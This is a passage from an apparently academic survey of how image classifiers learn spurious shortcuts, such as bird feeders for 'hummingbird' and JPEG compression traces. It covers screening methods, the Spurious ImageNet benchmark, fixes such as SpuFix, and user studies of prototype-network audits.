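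The labeller, a machine learning researcher, needed about 45 seconds per class (roughly four and a half seconds per component) and about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. They marked 337 components. A second person checked these and rejected 15 as false alarms, which left 322 shortcuts in 233 classes. Because the second person checked only marked components, they could not recover shortcuts that the first labeller had overlooked.

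### Feeders without birds

Neuhaus and colleagues tested their findings on real photographs from OpenImages, a collection of 9 million pictures. They sorted the pictures by a component's contribution and examined the first 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept a picture if the class object was absent and three ordinary classifiers also predicted the class. This left between 77 and 179 pictures for each class they illustrate. For example, the classifiers labeled photographs of graffiti "freight car" and photographs of leaves "koala".

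Many of the pictures for "hummingbird" showed red flowers instead of hummingbird feeders, parts of which imitate flowers. OpenImages contains few of these feeders, so the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for more. Someone who saw only the top training photographs would call the component "bird feeder", but the flowers show that the network responds to something broader.

These pictures show that the mistake happens with real photographs and several networks, but not how often it happens, because the researchers chose pictures that the networks got wrong. A small additional test gives a better idea of the frequency. The researchers collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, buildings beside canals and American flags, without using any network to choose them. The robust network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags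 "flagpole".

A photograph of a feeder may also share foliage or lighting with the training photographs, so it doesn't isolate the feeder as an intervention test would. Neuhaus and colleagues came closer to isolating cues by using an image generator to add them to other photographs. After it added graffiti, the robust network predicted "freight car", although no part of a train had appeared. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) altered the water's surface around a fireboat and around an alligator. Both predictions changed to "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible. In each case, the program optimised the image to activate the shortcut component, so it may have changed more than the cue a person notices. The published examples also don't show how often such edits succeed.

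### The Spurious ImageNet benchmark

Neuhaus and colleagues turned 100 of the shortcuts, each from a different class, into a benchmark called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs per shortcut. For each photograph, two people had to agree that it showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict the object's class.

The benchmark measures the AUC for each class. For "hummingbird", this is the probability that a classifier gives a higher hummingbird score to a random ImageNet test photograph of the bird than to a random benchmark photograph of the cue alone. The final score is the average over the 100 classes. The table gives some of the results, and its last column shows the effect of a repair called SpuFix. ViT models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, and the other models are convolutional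 networks.

| Classifier | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
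| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ViT-L | LAION-2B (captioned web images), then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

All the networks trained only on ImageNet scored below 0.9, whatever their design, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts come mainly from the training data. More accurate networks tended to do better, but ResNet-101 did much worse than the slightly less accurate ResNet-50.

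Pretraining on a larger dataset usually helped. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the cues, including flags and bird feeders, so training on it rewards a network for telling them apart from flagpoles and hummingbirds. The ConvNeXt-L in the table scored 0.943 before the final training on ImageNet, which then removed some of the benefit. The paper describes this loss as the general pattern, including for Swin transformers, but in its results the two Swin models with scores for both stages improved, from 0.808 to 0.877 and from 0.820 to 0.898.

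The comparison is also somewhat unfair to certain networks. Four classifiers, including the robust ResNet-50 and a smaller ConvNeXt, helped select the photographs, so the benchmark overrepresents their mistakes. Networks similar to these four are probably disadvantaged too.

A network can have a high AUC and still make the mistake, because AUC only compares scores. For "quill", where the cue is handwriting, the ConvNeXt-L with extra training data had an AUC of 0.93 but still labelled most of the photographs of handwriting "quill" (71% according to the paper's text, 76% according to a caption). For "puck", the AUC was 0.69 and every benchmark photograph received the label "puck". The puck in ImageNet's photographs is often tiny or invisible, so Neuhaus and colleagues think the network never learned the object and relies on the hockey players and the edge of the rink.

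### Repairing the class score with SpuFix

Since the class score is a sum of contributions, one can repair it by leaving some of them out. SpuFix subtracts the contribution of each marked component whenever it is positive:

repaired score = class score − Σ max(α*ₗ*(*x*), 0)

where the sum runs over the components that the labellers marked for that class. Like switching off PIP-Net's prototypes, this involves no retraining. To repair a different network, the program looks for the direction in that network's own weighted neuron values that varies most closely with the original component across the class's training images. It then removes the positive contribution of that direction.

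On the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. For "bookshop", where the cue is a storefront, the AUC rose from 0.332 to 0.932. The researchers had selected the benchmark photographs using the same component contributions that SpuFix removes, which could have exaggerated the benefit. The 30 photographs they collected without any network avoid this problem, and on these, mistakes fell from 21 to 7. Neuhaus and colleagues do not consider all of the lost accuracy a drawback, because cropping has removed the object from some test photographs, and the network had classified these correctly only by using the shortcut.

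The repair transfers only weakly to other networks. Most gained less than 0.02, though their accuracy also barely changed. The matched directions probably capture only part of what these networks use to detect the cue.

### Salient ImageNet: crowd workers and single neurons

Singla and Feizi (2021) had already screened part of ImageNet with top-activating images in *Salient ImageNet*. They also used a robust ResNet-50 but examined single neurons. For each class, they selected the five neurons with the largest product of average activation and weight. Five crowd workers then viewed each neuron's five top-activating images, along with heat maps and versions altered to exaggerate whatever the neuron responded to. Each worker judged whether this was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer was used.

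Across 232 classes, the workers judged that 160 of 1,160 neurons responded to something other than the object. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes. Its results differ from those of neural PCA partly because it used a different standard.

| | Salient ImageNet, extended | Neural PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Items inspected per class | 5 neurons | 10 components |
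| People judging | 5 crowd workers, by majority | 1 researcher, then a second person checking the marked components |
| Main requirement | The feature is not part of the object | The cue also dominates an image synthesised from grey |
| Shortcuts found | 630 in 357 classes | 322 in 233 classes |

Singla and Feizi tested their findings by adding noise to the regions that the heat maps marked. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the photographs of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any one of the shortcut regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to a part of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6 points. This is good evidence that the network relies on the surroundings. It doesn't show that water alone would make the network predict "drake", which Neuhaus and colleagues would require.

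Neuhaus and colleagues compared components with neurons more directly by applying neural PCA to Singla and Feizi's network and examining the top five of each for every class. The neurons often duplicated one another. For "badger", three of the five had exactly the same top-activating photographs. For "groom", four neurons had almost the same top-activating photographs, but the crowd workers judged three of them to be shortcuts and one to be part of the object, mostly by votes of three to two. The components for "groom" were more varied and included ones for brides, ceiling lights and trees. Components overlap less because they have to be perpendicular to one another.

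The five neurons for "hummingbird" were also similar to one another, and none of them revealed the feeder. Salient ImageNet reports no shortcut for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala".

This figure covers only shortcuts that Salient ImageNet missed, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the 100 classes from those where neural PCA had found a shortcut. Salient ImageNet reports shortcuts in 357 classes and neural PCA in 233, so in at least 124 classes only Salient ImageNet reports one. Some of those shortcuts may be too weak to trigger the class alone, but the published comparison does not establish how many.

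### What the screening can miss

The labeller saw only ten components per class, chosen because their synthesised images scored highly for the class. This is a sensible way to find cues that trigger a class on their own, but it could easily miss a cue that changes the decision only in combination with another. Singla and Feizi found more shortcuts among the neurons ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, and suggest that a thorough search may need more than five neurons per class.

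Neural PCA also misses cues that are equally strong in every training image of a class, because it looks for variation within the class. Such a cue raises the class average but doesn't show up in the components. The method would therefore miss the hospital tag in the worked example, which was identical on every diseased X-ray. Most natural cues vary in size and clarity, so they should leave some trace in the components.

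The labeller could recognise a feeder but was not an expert on most of the thousand classes. Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that labels such as "leaves" and "flowers" are coarse and that they could not tell whether the pictures showed particular species. Their screening also requires the heat maps to lie mostly off the object, which excludes misleading cues on the object itself, such as a leg band on a bird. Singla and Feizi say that their method may miss cues without a clear location, such as a person's gender.

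Even when people recognise a cue correctly, the component may also respond to other things, as the red flowers showed. In the extended Salient ImageNet study, crowd workers checked whether the heat maps marked the same thing in a larger sample of each class's images. They confirmed this for 96% of the neurons that responded to the object but only 87% of those that responded to a shortcut.

Finally, the screening uses a robust network, which may rely on different cues from the network people use in practice. Singla and colleagues found that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to shortcuts, and *Corner Cases* (2025) cites a similar result. Neuhaus and colleagues checked the shortcuts they found on ordinary classifiers to guard against false alarms, but this check cannot reveal shortcuts that only the ordinary classifiers have learned.

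*DiG-IN* gives examples of such model-specific mistakes. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, can classify a photograph by comparing it with class names. It labels a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon" and a plate of waffles "waffle iron", while a classifier trained on ImageNet assigns these labels low confidence. Augustin and colleagues found the mistakes by generating pictures on which the two models disagreed as much as possible, then confirmed them with real photographs. Their image generator keeps the pictures realistic, so it can also visualise the neurons of ordinary networks. They consider this clearer than top-activating photographs, which usually differ in many ways.

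### Searches with less human labour

More recent work tries to reduce the labeller's role. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, break a vision transformer's computation into thousands of "concepts" and interpret each one by its top-activating images. Their program flags a concept as a shortcut if it is strongly connected to a class but rarely active in photographs of that class from three datasets. It flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", in agreement with Neuhaus and colleagues.

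That agreement is encouraging because the network and the method are both different, but it concerns two shortcuts that were already known. The test could also flag a genuine part of an object that is seldom visible. The flagging is automatic, but a person still has to look at the images to work out what a concept represents.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) focuses on ImageNet photographs in which the object covers only a small part of the picture. The puck example suggests that these are good places to look for shortcuts.

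*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) uses the Spurious ImageNet classes to test models that answer questions about pictures. A language model proposes cues for each object, and an object detector ranks photographs by how clearly they show each cue. The system then asks the model being tested whether it sees the object, and compares its answers for the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs. When the object was absent, the five models tested wrongly reported it in 0.2% to 1.9% of the photographs without the cue and in 5.2% to 18.8% of those with it. Hosseini and colleagues write that the rate was at least 18 times higher with the cue, but for one model, Qwen 3.5, their figures show only about a tenfold increase. All these rates are for the most misleading cue in each class, because the system tries many cues and keeps the one with the largest effect.

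SpurLens can only test cues that the language model proposes. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) also starts from such proposals, but then optimises generated pictures until the audited model reports an object that a detector can't find. It uses these pictures to retrieve similar real photographs from a very large web collection. For three models and 380 kinds of object, including the 100 in Spurious ImageNet, the search found more than 950,000 photographs in over 19,000 groups. When people checked a sample, 5.2% of the photographs did contain the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous.

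Some of the groups had obvious causes, such as water cannons that led a model to predict "fireboat". Others were much stranger, with one model predicting "leopard" for photographs of beads and another predicting "dam" for pictures of cartoon frogs. The photographs come from the web rather than the models' training data, so they show the mistakes but not where the models learned them. Augustin and colleagues can only speculate that the leopard error is related to "leopard beads", which have a spotted pattern, although the beads in the photographs were of a different kind.

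## Compression and camera traces: shortcuts that an example cannot show

The people who screened ImageNet found bird feeders and graffiti because they could recognise them in a photograph. But cameras and image software also leave faint regularities in the pixels, which a network can use even when people cannot see them. Exemplars that share such a cue look like ordinary pictures of their class.

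### Compressing half of the birds

JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail, which slightly distorts the image. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) used these distortions as a planted shortcut. They randomly chose 100 of the 200 species in CUB-200-2011 and compressed those species' training photographs heavily, at a quality setting of 20%. They then trained ProtoPNets with three different backbones and tested each network twice, once with the same species' photographs compressed and once on the original photographs.

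| Backbone | Accuracy, test photographs compressed as in training | Accuracy, original test photographs | Accuracy of an ordinary ProtoPNet on original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 79.6% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.4% |

The photographs of half the species are identical in both tests, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from the other half, whose photographs are compressed in only one test. Since the species have similar numbers of photographs, accuracy on that half must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points when the compression was missing. With the compression present, the networks did better than ordinary ones, presumably because it narrowed the choice from 200 species to 100.

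The networks couldn't use compression to tell one compressed species from another, so they still had to learn about birds. That makes this shortcut harder to find than the coloured squares, which could have a prototype of their own. In Hoffmann and colleagues' published examples, the prototypes match the compressed test photographs in places that make sense to a person. When the original photograph replaces the compressed one, the scores drop sharply and different prototypes score highest.

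Hoffmann and colleagues describe the distortions as almost unrecognisable to humans, but they did not test this, and someone who enlarged a picture saved at such a low quality might well notice blocky edges. Even so, these patches would pass the laypeople's check in the bird experiments, because they lie on the bird. Zhang and colleagues found that sharpness alone could separate COVID-19 images from others, which suggests that cues of this kind also occur naturally.

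### Similar to the network, similar to the eye

Part-prototype explanations are based on the assumption that a network treats two patches as similar exactly when they look alike to a person. The compression experiment shows that looking alike to a person is not enough, because two nearly identical photographs got very different scores.

In ProtoPNet, compression can change a patch's similarity score without changing the bird in the image. Suppose a compressed patch is at a squared distance of 0.01 from a prototype, which gives a score of 4.6. Removing the compression leaves the bird unchanged but moves the patch vector, so that the squared distance rises to about 1.01 and the score falls to 0.7. A person comparing the two patches can't see the reason for this drop, because the score depends on every number in the vector, including those that encode compression.

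The other half of the assumption fails when the network gives two patches a high similarity score but a person sees them as different. To produce such a case, Hoffmann and colleagues took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as the bird's head. They then adjusted the pixels over 40 steps to lower the prototype's score on the head and raise it elsewhere, such as on the stomach. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the published examples, the head prototype matched the stomach with a high score, and the network still classified the species correctly.

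They repeated this on 200 photographs, trying to move each of the five strongest prototypes. At least one moved in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training the networks to resist such noise cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0% but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

The noise has to be calculated for a particular network, so it is unlikely to occur in an ordinary dataset and matters mainly if somebody wants to deceive the auditor. Compression is the more practical concern, because a developer who gathers pictures from several sources can easily end up with classes whose files were compressed differently.

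### What the camera leaves behind

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 47 vision encoders, networks that turn pictures into embeddings that other programs use. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph of a pair, an encoder had to retrieve the other from a larger collection as its nearest neighbour.

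The task was easier when the unrelated photographs in the collection came from the other type of camera. When they came from the same type as the query, one nearly perfect encoder's success rate fell below 85%. So for some queries, a photograph of something else taken with the same type of camera was closer to the query than a photograph of the same thing. Encoders trained on captioned images, such as CLIP, were the most sensitive to camera type.

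Ramos and colleagues also measured what share of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours on the photo site Flickr came from the same type of camera. The share was 70.0% for CLIP and between 53.1% and 59.0% for five other encoders. These figures are harder to interpret, because people photograph different things with phones than with cameras. To reduce the influence of content, they ran another test with 95% of each picture covered. For every encoder trained on captions, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers.

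In *Invisible Shortcuts*, a follow-up by the same group, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) point to correlations in the training data to explain why encoders learn these traces. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so traces of the lens help predict the caption.

To test this explanation, they recompressed ImageNet with 22 settings, all much milder than Hoffmann and colleagues' setting, and assigned one setting to each class. They varied the share of pictures that followed the assignment and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. As this share increased, the network became better at recognising compression and more easily misled by it. At high shares, it also became less accurate on the original test pictures. When every picture followed the assignment, the embeddings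 of two example classes were almost completely mixed, and pictures were grouped by compression setting instead.

The effect was much smaller without a planted link. Stojnić and colleagues classified test pictures by their nearest neighbours when each test picture shared its compression setting either with the training pictures of its own class or with those of all the other classes. For a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, accuracy differed between these two conditions by 2.7 percentage points. The difference was 4.2 points for resizing and 3.5 points in the test with paired cameras. These traces can therefore change which neighbours an auditor sees, but in this network they rarely override the content of the picture.

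### Reading the file instead of the picture

Suppose an auditor uses CLIP to find the ten nearest neighbours of a bird photograph, and seven come from the same type of camera. She sees ten ordinary photographs, probably of birds, whose differences in pose, lighting and background are easier to notice than a trace of the camera. Neither study tested what viewers notice, but even a visible trace would be easy to overlook, like the blurred backgrounds in images retrieved by influence rankings in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment.

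The auditor could also use the records that accompany the pictures to list each neighbour's camera, file format and compression setting, then check whether any value is more common among the neighbours than in the whole training set. Ramos and colleagues did this kind of check when they counted camera types. In a hospital, the list could include the scanner and department, which Badgeley and colleagues used to match patients. This works only for recorded attributes, and most image datasets don't include camera data. If one camera were overrepresented among the neighbours, she would still need an intervention test, such as recompressing the test image.

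### The box and the pixels behind it

Even when a cue is visible, the box around a prototype's patch may be in the wrong place. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* tested the boxes by deleting the pixels a method marks as most important, up to 2% of the image, and recomputing the prototype's score. If the marks are right, the score should fall quickly.

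The test covered ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and also draws its boxes from an enlarged grid of scores. On bird photographs, ProtoTree's prototypes kept an average of 98% of their score during the deletions, so the marked pixels had little effect on the score. When the researchers chose the pixels by relevance propagation, the method Gautam and colleagues used on the watermarked horses, the average fell to about 77%.

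With the enlarged grid, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to lie on the background, but with relevance propagation only one did (0.5%). A third method, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, gave 8.7%. The true share is therefore uncertain, although relevance propagation did best in the deletion test. For a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the share fell only from 2.0% with the enlarged grid to 1.3% with relevance propagation, probably because its photographs were cropped around the bird and a misplaced box was still likely to land on it.

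Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, left the pixels inside the box unchanged and had a program alter those outside it to lower the prototype's score as much as possible. If the score depended only on the contents of the box, it would not change, but in one published example it fell by 75%. Of the four kinds of network they tested, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on most measures.

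The program searches for the most damaging change, so the test doesn't measure how much the surroundings matter in ordinary photographs. Schlinge and colleagues instead used random noise outside the marked region, which they located by relevance propagation. Prototypes still shifted, most in ProtoPool, a network whose classes share prototypes, and least in PIP-Net. Better drawing methods therefore help, but how much depends on the network.

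Sacha and colleagues also propose a fix, in which the network processes each training picture a second time with everything outside the box hidden. Training then penalizes differences between the prototype's responses in the two passes. Combined with random masking of the training pictures, this made all four kinds of network more stable. The extra pass increased training time by about 40%.

### How many prototypes guarantee a prediction?

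An auditor usually sees only the prototypes with the highest scores. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) ask how many prototypes she would need to see for the prediction to follow from them. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary network that distinguishes two species of penguin.

| Prototype | Score in the picture | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin |
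|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts "royal". An explanation that shows only the strongest prototype would be "because of the royal's beak". But if the two emperor prototypes had scored 6 and 7 instead of 1 and 3, the network would have predicted "emperor" by 137 to 115, even though the royal's beak would still be the strongest prototype.

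Soria and colleagues therefore add prototypes to the explanation in order of their scores until no such reversal is possible. At each step, each hidden prototype could have any score from zero to the lowest score shown. Once the royal's beak and the neck patch are shown, no hidden score can exceed 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor's beak and the black back each score 3 and the crest scores 0. Royal still has the higher total, 95 to emperor's 81, so these two prototypes are enough to guarantee the answer.

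Real networks needed far more. The table gives averages for ProtoPNets that started with ten prototypes per class.

| Pictures | Prototypes at the start | Needed when the prediction was right | Needed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 2,000 | 217 | 352 |
| Cars | 1,960 | 12 | 141 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 194 | 526 |
| Pets | 370 | 68 | 123 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 37 | 62 |

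Soria and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all explanations with ten prototypes are misleading seems too strong. Their guarantee covers every combination of scores, including ones that no photograph would produce, so the results don't show that 217 prototypes noticeably affected each bird's classification. They do show that an explanation with ten prototypes can't rule out an important contribution from another prototype, which could be the shortcut. The problem is worst for misclassified images, which are otherwise the best place to look for shortcuts.

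Schlinge and colleagues used a measure closer to ordinary use, counting the prototypes that scored at least a tenth as high as the strongest one in the same picture. On the bird images, the average was 1,348 of 2,000 for ProtoPNet and 68 of 858 for PIP-Net. A short list therefore includes a larger share of the active prototypes for PIP-Net, but still omits most of them.

### Training on altered copies

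The most direct fix for the compression shortcut is to compress training pictures at random. When Hoffmann and colleagues gave every training photograph a 50% chance of compression, regardless of species, the networks scored between 74.6% and 76.6% on the partly compressed test set and between 76.3% and 77.7% on the original one. The gap between the two test sets shrank from more than 30 percentage points to less than two. The prototypes' scores also became more stable, though they still shifted somewhat. But this fix requires knowing about the compression already, so it doesn't help people discover the shortcut.

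Altering training images more broadly may remove traces that nobody has identified. Stojnić and colleagues added random colour changes, blur and conversion to grey when training a ResNet-50. The misleading effect of compression fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points, that of resizing from 4.2 to 1.8 and that of the camera from 3.5 to 1.6, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.3%. They also added a layer to the finished network and trained it to hide compression. This also reduced the effects of resizing and the camera, to 2.3 points each.

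PIP-Net's training also uses altered copies of pictures, which may explain why it was the most stable network when Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the colours, noise, blur and compression of whole pictures. Such alterations need more care in medicine, because blur could erase a fine fracture along with the traces of the scanner.

### Purer prototypes, more pictures and captions

Other replies try to make prototypes easier to interpret. One is to train for purity, so that all of a prototype's patches show the same part of the object. PIP-Net scored well on purity, but only over each prototype's ten best patches. Schlinge and colleagues measured consistency over the whole test set and found it low for every network, with PIP-Net only slightly ahead. They used a different formula and a coarser grid than the original study, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a prototype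 that looks pure in its ten best patches may be less pure in others. Purity also wouldn't expose a reliance on compression, because a prototype that always lands on the head is perfectly pure even if it responds only to heads in compressed photographs.

Showing several patches for each prototype makes their common pattern clearer when a single patch is ambiguous. Elhadri and colleagues give the example of a brown thrasher, a North American songbird, but note that the viewer still has to work out what the pattern means. If all the patches come from compressed photographs, adding more will only strengthen the impression that the prototype represents a head.

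A caption could state which visual properties a prototype responds to when the pictures don't make this clear. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation* describes a method by Nauta, Jutte and colleagues that changes the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of a whole picture and measures how much each prototype's score changes. An auditor could then label a patch "responds to colour more than shape". Elhadri and colleagues describe LucidPPN, a network that builds colour into the explanation from the start but leaves out shape and texture.

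Captions are the most likely of these replies to expose an invisible cue, because they are based on a small intervention test for each prototype. If the tests included changes in compression, the bird prototypes would stand out, since their scores dropped when Hoffmann and colleagues removed it. However, the auditor would still have to think of testing compression.

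## How much a person can inspect: 1,509 bird prototypes and the arithmetic of looking

An auditor can also miss an obvious shortcut if she never reaches the exemplar that shows it or sees the cue too rarely to notice a pattern. A part-prototype network for 200 bird species can have more than a thousand prototypes, and few studies have measured what people find among so many. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* includes one such study, which tests a tool that lets people correct a network as they inspect it.

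### Removing a prototype in seconds

The tool, Proto-RSet, avoids the slow retraining that earlier corrections required. Its name comes from "Rashomon set", a term for all the models that perform about equally well on the same data. For a deep network this set is far too large to compute, so the researchers keep the backbone and prototypes of one trained ProtoPNet and vary only the weights of the last layer. If *w*₀ stands for the weights with the lowest training loss, *L*₀, then the loss for other weights *w* is roughly

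loss(*w*) ≈ *L*₀ + ½ (*w* − *w*₀)ᵀ *H* (*w* − *w*₀)

where *H* is the Hessian, as in the formula for influence functions. The researchers accept any weights whose loss stays under a limit, usually 1.1 times *L*₀. These weights fill an ellipsoid around *w*₀. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which leaves a flat slice of the ellipsoid. If the slice is empty, every acceptable model needs the prototype, and the program warns the user.

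Suppose the lowest loss is 1.0, the limit is 1.1, and two prototypes each have a weight of 2 and a curvature of 0.1. If they respond to unrelated pictures, setting the first weight to zero adds ½ × 0.1 × 2² = 0.2 to the loss, which brings it to 1.2 and exceeds the limit. If they respond to nearly the same pictures, so that the entry of *H* linking them is 0.09, the second weight can rise from 2 to 3.8 to compensate. The loss then grows by only 0.038, so the program allows the removal.

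In a similar published example, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. This reweighting keeps the model accurate, but if both prototypes match the same coloured square, the second takes over from the first, so the auditor has to find and remove every prototype of the square. Each removal takes at most a few seconds.

### What 31 people removed

For the user study, the researchers added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and left photographs of the other 100 species unchanged. The resulting ProtoPNet had 1,509 prototypes. The researchers judged 27 of them to be clearly confounded, meaning that the prototype's box lay entirely on a square and the three most similar training patches were also squares. They had picked this network because it did much better on training photographs than on clean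 ones, which showed that it had learned the shortcut.

They recruited participants online and told them to remove every prototype that focused entirely on one of the added patches, as quickly as possible. Anyone who found all the errors within 30 minutes would get a $10 bonus.

Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers rejected 20, either for finding no more than two of the 27 prototypes or for removing more than two from photographs without squares. On average, the remaining 31 removed 80.8 prototypes (standard deviation 44.6) and took 33.6 minutes, or about 1.3 seconds for each prototype in the model. Four people earned the bonus.

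An auditor should expect worse results than these, because the study excluded the two in five participants who finished but failed a lenient test. The researchers could identify them only because they already had a list of the right answers. Nobody has such a list for a natural shortcut, so the careless reviews would be counted too.

The test was also lenient, since three correct finds out of 27 were enough to pass. Participants could remove any number of harmless prototypes from the 100 marked species without penalty, because only removals from unmarked photographs counted against them. The paper describes all 80.8 removals as confounded prototypes, but this is three times the number the researchers considered clear cases. Some of the others probably lay partly on squares, and some were mistakes, since the researchers mark several false positives in one participant's feedback.

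The published results don't include how many of the 27 a typical participant found. The four bonuses give only a minimum for how many people found them all, because others could have done so after the half hour was up. When the researchers corrected the model using feedback from one person who had found all 27 clear cases, seven prototypes still lay mostly on squares. ProtoPDebug, the retraining method of Bontempelli and colleagues, left 21 when given the same feedback.

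The instructions told participants that the cue was a coloured patch, so the study tested whether they could confirm a known cue. They could scan for flat colour and ignore the birds. Without this hint, they would have had to judge whether each image patch was a sensible way to recognise a species, and 1.3 seconds is little time for that.

Proto-RSet took 2.1 minutes of computing time per participant, compared with 93.7 for ProtoPDebug. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by half a percentage point. Those photographs contain no squares, so this figure doesn't show whether pasting a square onto a bird would still change the network's answer.

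### The suspect that had to stay

The researchers also applied Proto-RSet to HAM10000, a set of skin lesion photographs in seven categories. Their network had 21 prototypes, and they objected to ten that either fell outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, which left 12, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. For the tenth, the program displayed a warning that no acceptable model could do without it. When the researchers removed it anyway and then repeated the other removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

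The paper presents the warning as protection against an unreasonable request, and it is useful to know beforehand how much accuracy a removal would lose. For somebody looking for shortcuts, though, a suspicious prototype that the model needs to maintain its accuracy is a reason to investigate further. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network would also have lost accuracy on its combined test if it couldn't recognise the hospital.

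Harmless explanations are also possible. With 21 prototypes for seven categories, this one may have been the last useful prototype of its category, or the box may have been in the wrong place. An intervention test on the skin inside the box would help decide between these explanations.

### Five examples and a cue in 15% of the pictures

Most audits show far fewer exemplars than 1,509, so an auditor may see too few to notice a spurious cue. If a cue appears in a share *p* of a class's images and she sees *n* of them at random, the probability that she sees the cue at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. But she will rarely make anything of a single appearance. A feeder in one of five hummingbird images looks like an accident, and begins to look like a pattern when it appears in three.

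The table gives both probabilities for a cue that appears in 15% of the images. Neuhaus and colleagues found a whole feeder in that share of hummingbird photographs.

| Random exemplars | Cue appears at least once | Cue appears at least three times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 80% | 18% |
| 20 | 96% | 60% |
| 40 | 99.8% | 95% |

Five random exemplars will therefore almost never show the pattern, even though nearly one picture in six contains the cue. Rarer cues are much harder to find. If a cue appears in 1% of the images, an auditor needs 299 random pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

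These figures assume that a person who sees the cue often enough will recognise it as a pattern. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues tested a similar assumption in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022). They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs. In borderline pictures, where leg position did not distinguish the two, the animal's colour helped predict the class, and the trained network used it. Changing the colour flipped 7% of the network's predictions, compared with 42% for leg position.

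Participants saw a grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by how confidently the network assigned them to one animal or the other. They then judged whether each of five named attributes was relevant to the network. In the first study, 49% of the 43 participants recognised that colour was relevant, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the second study, 59% of those who used the grid recognised this.

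The written answers suggest a reason. Many participants expected every picture to fit the rule, so a single blue Stretchy convinced them that colour didn't matter, and most of them missed the colour cue. Others accepted that a cue could be useful without being reliable. An auditor who sees two feeders and three plain hummingbirds could easily dismiss the feeders for the same reason.

Sixt and colleagues also tried two more elaborate explanations. One group saw pictures that a generative network had gradually altered to change the prediction. In this group, 82% identified the colour, but 21% wrongly judged the background relevant, compared with 4% of those who saw the grid, apparently because the edits changed the background very slightly. Another group saw rows of five example pictures with highlighted regions, each row standing for a "concept" found by a program. They answered only 32% of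 all the questions correctly, worse than guessing. The highlighting usually covered the whole animal, so it couldn't separate colour from shape, and the concepts correlated only weakly with the network's output.

In the pilot studies, people considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Participants in the blinded test with the dog classifier rated whether to recommend a model, so some who approved the classifier may have noticed its shortcut and not minded.

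### Ranking and clustering

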